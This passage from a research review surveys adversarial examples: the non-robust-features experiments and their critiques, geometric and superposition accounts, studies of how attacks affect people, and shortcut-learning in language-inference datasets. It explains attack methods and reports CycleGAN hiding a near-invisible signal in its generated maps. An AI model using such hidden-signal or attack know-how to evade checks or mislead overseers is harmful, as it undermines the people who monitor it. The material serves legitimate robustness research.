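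### A training set in which the labels look wrong

The robust set shows that removing some features makes a network less fragile. It doesn't show that the removed features were any use for recognising pictures. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the non-robust features pointed to the right class:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog".
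3. They changed the picture by at most ε until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They saved the changed picture with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, every label in the next-class set looks wrong. The pictures labelled "deer", for example, are plainly cats. A network that learned from what people see would call ordinary cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

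| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had trained on cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog". The faint change to the cat pictures was the only thing in its training set that linked the label "deer" to real deer.

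The network also learned something from the visible objects. On 16.2% of the test pictures, it gave the next class, which is the answer its training labels would suggest to a person. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, a network trained on the resulting pictures gave the next class 65.5% of the time and the right class 5.8% of the time. This control shows that small changes with wrong labels are not enough to teach a network the right classes unless the changes carry the features that an ordinary network uses.

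The model of Tsipras and colleagues gives the same result. Suppose we shift a positive example's weak features by 0.06, so that they look negative, and label the example negative. In a training set made this way, the strong feature disagrees with the assigned label 95% of the time, while the average of the weak features agrees with it 99.9% of the time. An ideal learner would therefore rely mostly on the weak features and treat the strong one as slight evidence for the opposite label. This rule is still right on more than 99% of ordinary examples.

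Non-robust features may also explain why a change that fools one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data should pick up similar faint patterns, so an attack on those patterns should work on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a next-class set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

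*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that non-robust features are useful for prediction. It suggests that people miss them because of limited visual acuity, or because they cannot see fine patterns spread across a whole picture. This fits the finding by Wolff and colleagues that a slight blur made a network's errors more like people's. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, people resist attacks better partly because they ignore features that would make them more accurate on ordinary pictures.

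### A hidden signal in generated maps

Networks can also use faint patterns to pass information to one another. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards the networks for producing realistic maps and photographs, and for recovering the original photograph from the map.

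A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so converting a photograph to a map and back should lose detail. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that little was lost. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When they amplified the contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas of the map that had looked empty. Random noise with a standard deviation of just 3/256 ruined the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

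Chu and colleagues could also make the second network produce almost any photograph they wanted by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. This is effectively an adversarial example, and in this case the faint pattern certainly carries information. CycleGAN's training process created the pattern, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs already contain the patterns used in the wrong-label experiment.

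### Objections from 2019

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper and a reply from the original group in August 2019. Some of the comments offered other explanations for the wrong-label result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that small changes can also carry traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1, which is far too little to turn a cat into a dog. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but moving it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a slight correlation. A network could learn from this correlation without using any non-robust feature. Goh estimated that this leakage explains at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the random-label set.

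Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the next-class set to prevent this. In that set, the robust features start out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a nudge of 0.1 can't reverse that. The reply seems right, and it makes the 43.7% stronger evidence than the higher figure for random labels.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which is known as distillation. His experiments showed that networks can learn from a model's ordinary mistakes. For example, a mediocre model may label a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green. A new network trained on that label will learn to associate green with "frog", which helps it recognise real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but argued that it supports their view, because the new network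 can only benefit from copying a feature if that feature works on ordinary pictures.

The definition of non-robust features is a weaker point. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described how adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one gives a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because, under it, every source of data has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition is too loose, but noted that such combinations could not produce the next-class result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

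### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples really are bugs. The usual attack looks for any small change that makes one network choose the target class. Nakkiran looked for changes that did this but left ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, with the correct answer. In symbols, the attack made the following sum small, where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, y is the correct class and t is the target:

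L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

When the change to each pixel value was limited, these attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas the usual attack fooled a freshly trained one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A new network trained on the usual kind of adversarial example got 23.7% of ordinary pictures right. One trained on the new kind got 2.5% right and gave the next class for 75.9%, because it had learned from what the training pictures visibly showed and not from the faint change.

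These results also show that networks learn from both faint and visible features, and that which kind they rely on more when the two conflict depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's version of the original experiment, the network gave the next class 40.4% of the time and the right class 23.7% of the time. When the attack limited the overall length of the perturbation, the network gave the next class 27.3% of the time and the right class 33.2%.

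In another demonstration, Nakkiran made pictures that were all black or all white apart from a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule can classify them correctly even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the 10,000 training pictures. After it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones, it failed on almost every test picture when an attacker changed each pixel by 0.01. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. The law of robustness, a theorem about networks that fit their training data exactly, relates this kind of fragility to the size of the network.

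Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, so that fixing the bugs would not make networks robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not fool other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, as they would expect if attacks transfer because networks share features. The evidence from both sides suggests that there are at least two kinds of adversarial example, and that the usual methods of attack mostly find the kind that other networks can learn from.

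### Dimples in the decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the wrong-label result geometrically. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, like points on a thin sheet, the manifold, floating in a room. The network has to separate cats from guacamole with a boundary surface. According to Shamir and colleagues, training first pulls this boundary close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below the cat pictures and just above the guacamole pictures. The boundary runs along the sheet rather than cutting through it like a wall between the two groups, as one might expect.

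The shortest way across the boundary is therefore straight up or down, off the sheet, to a place where no natural photograph lies. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise instead of guacamole. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, then split adversarial changes into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part was almost enough on its own to change the network's answer, while the part along the sheet barely affected it. But the part along the sheet looked meaningful. When the change was meant to turn a handwritten 8 into a 2, for example, this part went towards opening the loops.

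In the wrong-label experiment, the first network's boundary lies a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. To fool it, the attacker moves the cats down by 2ε and labels them "guacamole", and moves the guacamole up by 2ε and labels it "cat". A second network trained on these pictures must put its boundary just above the lowered cats and just below the raised guacamole. This is almost exactly where the first boundary was, so the second network gets ordinary pictures right.

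On this account, the faint change depends only on which way the first network's boundary lay, and need not correspond to anything that distinguishes cats from guacamole in ordinary photographs. Shamir and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial training, which they think deepens the dimples but otherwise leaves the boundary much the same. They say the two accounts may be complementary, with the directions off the sheet corresponding to non-robust features.

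Shamir and colleagues' geometric account leaves open why attacks transfer between separately trained networks, a question the non-robust features account answers well. They suggest only that the common shape of the sheet has something to do with it. Their direct pictures of clinging and dimpling come from data in two or three dimensions. For CIFAR-10 they could measure only the average distance from the test pictures to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

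### Changing the training goal

If non-robust features are real properties of photographs, we might expect them to help with more than one kind of learning. Li and colleagues trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets using three tasks that need no labels: recognising altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise (diffusion). They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

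For each way of training, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy each set gave by the accuracy ordinary pictures gave. A set's score was its lowest ratio across the three training goals and ordinary labelled training. On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

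This limits the features' usefulness, but it is consistent with the result of Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features predict labels. Learning them may do little to improve a network's performance on another training task. Contrastive learning often blurs and recolours pictures, which could erase faint patterns. When a network is trained to fill in patches, missing a pattern that hardly changes the pixels adds little to its error. Training with labels would favour features suited to labelling, but both sets came from networks trained this way, and the robust set still transferred well.

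### More features than neurons

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. They also call these concepts "features", in a narrower sense than a function of the input. A layer with 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more concepts than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. This unwanted activation is called interference.

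Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures because only a few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 concepts each overlap with "deer" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for "deer" goes up by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although none of the 100 has changed much.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarer in the data. As superposition increased, the networks generally became easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody could measure superposition directly in real image classifiers, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, could reconstruct a layer's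 values from a few active features. The autoencoder did better on adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that they had less superposition. However, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real classifier to see whether its robustness changed too.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) could control adversarial vulnerability by narrowing a single layer just before the output. In their toy networks, they calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between classes, and a standard search found attacks in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where identical directions score 1 and random ones average 0). When the layer had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks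 trained on uncorrelated inputs, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced separate networks into the same arrangement of overlaps.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls it more indirect. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether overlaps between the ten classes predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with only two dimensions before the output but 0.16 with ten, and attacks still succeeded with ten. So overlap between the classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on a classifier with enough dimensions for its classes, although earlier layers could still have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

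They also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. They think the same concept can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to other concepts and fragile in a network that does not. Ilyas and colleagues think fragility depends on the pattern in the picture and on which changes the attacker may make.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. In a toy network like Gorton and Lewis's, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were faint. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones, at all four levels of rarity tested. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition. This suggests that superposition may fall because the network drops non-robust features, rather than the reverse. But Elimadi had made the non-robust features 30 times fainter than the others,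 in a network that only reconstructs its input, so it is not very surprising that the network dropped them.

### Telling the accounts apart

One could test the feature account against the dimple account by training a network on the next-class set, then showing it ordinary pictures with their faint patterns removed. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, its accuracy should fall sharply, because it uses those patterns to recognise a deer. On the dimple account, its accuracy should stay roughly the same, because the network classifies a picture by its position along the sheet, and the faint change mattered only in training. Removing fine detail can reduce any network's accuracy, so the test would need a comparison with a network trained on ordinary pictures.

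To tell whether non-robust features or superposition is the main cause of fragility, researchers would have to reduce superposition throughout a real classifier without changing its training pictures. If superposition is the main cause, the classifier should become robust even though the pictures still contain faint, predictive patterns. If those patterns are the main cause, it should stay fragile as long as it uses them. Ilyas and colleagues came close to the reverse experiment when they kept the architecture but trained on their robust set, which improved robustness. But changing the data can also alter superposition, so someone would need to measure superposition in networks trained on that set.

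The accounts also differ in how easily they explain why people are hard to fool. If adversarial changes alter faint but predictive patterns, people may be protected because they don't see or use those patterns, and a network with human eyesight and human priors should be protected too. If superposition is the cause, human robustness is harder to explain, because a brain presumably also has to represent many concepts with a limited number of neurons. That account would need a further reason why interference doesn't make people equally fragile, or evidence that adversarial pictures do affect people slightly.

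## Showing people the images that fool networks

Since 2018, several groups have shown adversarial examples to people and found that the images affect them, though less than they affect networks. Before then, most researchers assumed that adversarial examples had no effect on people, but hardly anyone had tested this.

### Brief flashes

Nobody can compute an attack on a person's brain, so researchers have to make the images with networks and hope they also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool a viewer the attacker has never had access to. They also blurred each network's input roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each colour value could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.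 Viewers could notice the changes, but rarely named the object differently if they had time to look.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the experimenters turned the change meant to fool networks upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped change was just as large but no longer lined up with the picture. The upright changes fooled two networks 57 to 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to make them. Flipped changes altered the same networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

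People also made more errors with the upright changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

The upright changes may cause part of this difference by covering up important details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they altered an image of an aeroplane so that the networks would classify it as a dog, using a slightly larger change of 40 steps, and let participants answer only "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the attack's target answer more than half the time, which is hard to explain by lost detail alone.

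It is unclear why more time protects people. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people more robust. But the networks used to make the images had no feedback connections, so the images may not work on a system that uses such connections. In that case, people with unlimited time could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### Guessing what a machine would answer

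Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, and picked the machine's 74% of the time.

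For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, usually close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that by this measure someone who matches the machine on 2 of 48 pictures counts the same as someone who matches it on all 48. They calculated the average agreement from the same data.

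| Pictures and choice of answers | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
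| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract patterns and offered people the network's label for each, alongside three others that matched an obvious visual feature of the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the other labels were random. The network had given its labels more than 99% confidence, out of a thousand possible ones.

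People therefore seem to notice some of the cues the network uses, such as colour and curvature, but these cues rarely lead them to one particular object. The experiments also don't show that anybody was fooled. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, whereas a network has to pick a label. They also doubt that people could guess the network's answer when an image has thousands of tiny alterations spread across it, the kind that made adversarial examples famous.

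### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested these finer changes, altering each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, participants might see an omelette altered towards "cat" beside the same omelette altered towards another class, and were asked which picture looked more like a cat. Both pictures plainly showed an omelette, so participants could not choose between them by identifying the object.

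Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants. Averaged over the four sizes of change, people chose the picture the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even when changes were limited to 2 steps, they chose it 52% of the time in the omelette type of experiment. People also gave different answers for the same pair of pictures depending on which class the experimenters asked about, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

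A network that had not been used to make the pictures responded as the attack intended 85.3% of the time at the 2-step limit. People made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. So faint changes push people in the same direction as networks, but usually not far enough to change their answer.

The superposition account requires this slight effect on people, but the effect doesn't favour that account over the others. The same effect would be expected if people made weak use of the non-robust features that networks use. Veerabadran and colleagues' explanation is closer to this feature-based one, since they think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures.

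### Attacks made with adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect when they made the pictures with adversarially trained networks. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, including dog, frog, crab and insect.

The size of a change was again its overall length, with colour values from 0 to 1. At a length of 30, changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same length made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

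These changes are small compared with the difference between two typical photographs, which has a length of about 130. But a change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, alters each value by about 20 steps out of 255. That is about ten times the 2-step limit in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment. A length of 30 is also about ten times that of the attacks used to train the most effective network. The large effect therefore doesn't mean that people are fooled by changes they can't see.

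The kind of change still matters. Random noise of this length does not disturb human recognition, and blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same length, had no effect either. The changes produced with the adversarially trained network were unusually efficient at making a picture look like something else to a person.

Whether the participants were mistaken depends on who decides what the altered picture shows. If a photograph of a frog now looks like a dog, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues tried to rule this out by using changes that didn't fool people who had time to look. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the effect was much the same for any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so looking slightly longer didn't help people recognise the original object.

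### Why people have had an easier test

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how changing each of the 150,528 values in a picture would affect the network's error. This gradient takes one run forwards through the network and one backwards, and the attacker can repeat the calculation hundreds of times for a single picture. Nobody can do this with a brain, so every attack on people described so far is a transfer attack, in which images are computed on networks and then shown to people.

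Transfer attacks miss any weakness that the person doesn't share with the networks. Nakkiran's attacks, for example, fooled the network they were made for but almost never a freshly trained one. If each person has weaknesses that are just as individual, none of these experiments would have found them.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to attacking a brain directly. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, they developed a way to target the activity of neurons in primate visual systems, and found these neurons about as sensitive as adversarially trained networks. This doesn't show that the animal would get the answer wrong, because it might still recognise an object when some of its neurons respond differently.

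A fair test would attack people and networks in the same way, either directly or by transfer. Using transfer for both is practical, and two of the studies come close to it. In one, at the 2-step limit, 52% of people's answers went in the attack's direction, against 85.3% for a network that also faced a transferred attack. In the other, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second adversarially trained network and found that people needed changes about twice as large for the same disruption. People were more robust in both comparisons, but Gaziv and colleagues' second network had the same design as the one used to create the attack and differed only in its training run, so the attack should transfer to it more easily than to a brain.

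A fair test would also have to give people and networks the same visible detail, since the eye blurs away some of what a network receives. People who played no other part in the experiment would have to decide, without time pressure, what each altered picture shows.

### Human accuracy on attacked pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can label attacked pictures. They trained a network that correctly labelled 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps, a record at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong.

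On average, the raters labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly, which was about 25% lower than on the same pictures before the attack. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy over the whole test would have been 90.46%, but this is an upper bound because nobody checked those pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figure also doesn't measure human robustness under attack, since the attack targeted the network and not the raters.

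The network's score is also hard to interpret because the benchmark counted some reasonable answers as errors. Bartoldson and colleagues used answers from the raters and GPT-4 to judge that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had arguably turned the picture into something else. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the upper bound for people rises to 96.46%, so a gap remains.

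### Do adversarially trained networks see as people do?

An attack on an adversarially trained network often changes what people see too, which suggests that the network relies on some of the same features that people do. Gaziv and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the internal values of these networks match recordings from primate visual cortex more closely than those of ordinary networks do. But more adversarial training doesn't always bring a network closer to people. In the Gaziv experiment, attacks on networks trained against changes of length 3 altered people's answers more than attacks on networks trained against changes of length 1 or 10. The researchers don't claim that people become robust through anything like adversarial training.

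Another way to compare networks with people is to look at everything a network would call a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave one class a probability above 90%. They did this many times for each class and measured how many directions the resulting pictures varied in. If λⱼ is the variance of the pictures in direction j, then

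effective dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

This measure is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and 3,072 if it is spread equally over all the directions available to a CIFAR-10 picture. It was about 10 for ordinary photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the pictures that an ordinary network accepted, which looked like noise. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower values, but even the most robust ones were at about 250. For the most robust network in the examples, some of the pictures made from noise looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but the pictures for most classes were still unrecognisable to people.

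Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept vast numbers of pictures that people would reject. The noise pictures support this, but the comparison of dimensions is rougher. It uses photographs to represent what people accept, although people also recognise drawings and grainy pictures. If a network accepts a picture after only a tiny adjustment, the picture also keeps most of the variation of its starting noise, so the method itself contributes to the high dimensions measured for fragile networks.

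### Pictures made to split robust classifiers

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested adversarially trained networks on pictures in which people do see objects. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures that two of them labelled differently, each with high confidence. Two of the classifiers were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

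For each picture, they assigned one class to each classifier, such as "lion" to the first and "race car" to the second. An image generator trained on ImageNet produced 22 candidate pictures at a time, and the search favoured those with a low value of

−log P₁(lion) − log P₂(race car),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned classes. This value is low only if the first classifier is confident that it sees a lion and the second that it sees a race car. The search changed the generator's input and not individual pixels, so the pictures contained object-like forms.

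The researchers kept the three most divisive pictures for each combination of classifier pair and ordered class pair. With six classifier pairs and 56 class pairs, this made 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two assigned classes without a time limit. Ten people saw each picture.

| Predictor of a participant's answer | Share of answers predicted |
|---|---|
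| Classifier, on pictures made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Same classifiers, on pictures made to split two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |

People mostly agreed with each other, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to classify. Even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers gave that answer only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

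However, the way the researchers chose the pictures explains part of this result. The two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture and participants had to choose between them, so each response agreed with exactly one classifier. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, whatever people answered. The result is still informative because all four scored close to that average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated answers that followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%. So none of the four classifies these pictures as people do.

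The 50% also doesn't show how often a classifier disagrees with people on ordinary photographs. Suppose two classifiers each disagree with people on 1% of pictures, and never on the same ones. They then disagree with each other on 2% of pictures, and each matches people on half of those. Both would score 50% if a search found only the pictures they disagree on, although each agrees with people on 99% of all pictures.

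The 17 other classifiers are a better guide to the general difference between people and networks, because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the pictures. These classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The comparison may still favour people somewhat. The 17 classifiers were also adversarially trained on ImageNet and may share weaknesses with the original four, whereas nobody searched for pictures that people would disagree about.

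Such a search could in principle be run on a person, because the method needs only a classifier's outputs and not its gradients. But one run could take 500 rounds of 22 pictures, or 11,000 pictures. At two seconds per answer, a person would have to work continuously for about six hours to produce one picture. The search would probably take even longer because a person would give a single answer each time, not a precise probability.

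Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between resistance to attack and agreement with people. This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' results. Adversarial training requires a classifier to give the same answer when a training photograph is changed slightly, here by up to 4 steps per colour value, but it doesn't directly constrain the classifier's answers to pictures that differ more. A network can learn some of the features people use and still place the boundary between lions and race cars differently from people.

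## Language and medical tests passed through accidental cues

Networks can also pass a test by using dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns that predict the label only because of how somebody made the dataset. Non-robust features are usually too faint for people to notice, but many artefacts are easy to see once someone points them out. Some of the clearest cases come from tests of language understanding and chest X-rays.

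### Sentence pairs written by crowd workers

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

Networks need many such pairs for training, so crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Each worker received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that the woman sold the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

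Labelling a hypothesis reliably should require reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of the MultiNLI test set correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 to 35%.

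To find the words that gave the answers away, they calculated

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is above zero if a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. In SNLI, "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" pointed to contradiction. Someone who is asleep can't be doing whatever the caption describes, and a cat is a handy way to contradict a caption about a dog. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" pointed to entailment, because workers replaced specific words like "beach", "dog" and "guitar" with general ones. Neutral hypotheses often added a detail such as "tall" or "sad", and they were longer.

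Each of these cues is weak by itself. "Sleeping", for example, appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. The classifier did well by combining many such cues, much as the learner in Tsipras and colleagues' model combined its weak features.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that pairs written by language models, not just those written by crowd workers, contain giveaway cues, and that different models seem to produce similar ones.

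Gururangan and colleagues then tested three networks that read both sentences. The best got 93.4% right on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and 72.7% on the pairs it had got wrong. A network that used only the same giveaway words would have scored close to zero on the second group, so this one had learned something about how the two sentences relate, although its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much it had learned.

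Deleting the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" creates a new artefact, because the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

### Three shortcuts based on word overlap

Giveaway words are not the only artefact in these datasets. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks also judged entailment by how much the two sentences overlap. They described three such shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

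- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies any sentence made from its words. This rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

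Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. Following the shortcuts always leads to the answer "entailment", which is correct for only half of the pairs. The researchers trained four networks on MultiNLI, one of which was BERT, among the best language models at the time. They also gave part of HANS to crowd workers.

| | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, entailment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
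| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| Crowd workers | 92% | 75% | 77% |

The networks almost always answered "entailment". People made plenty of mistakes, but about equally often in both halves, so they were probably not using these shortcuts. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. (Copies of BERT that differ only in their training run can score quite differently on HANS.)

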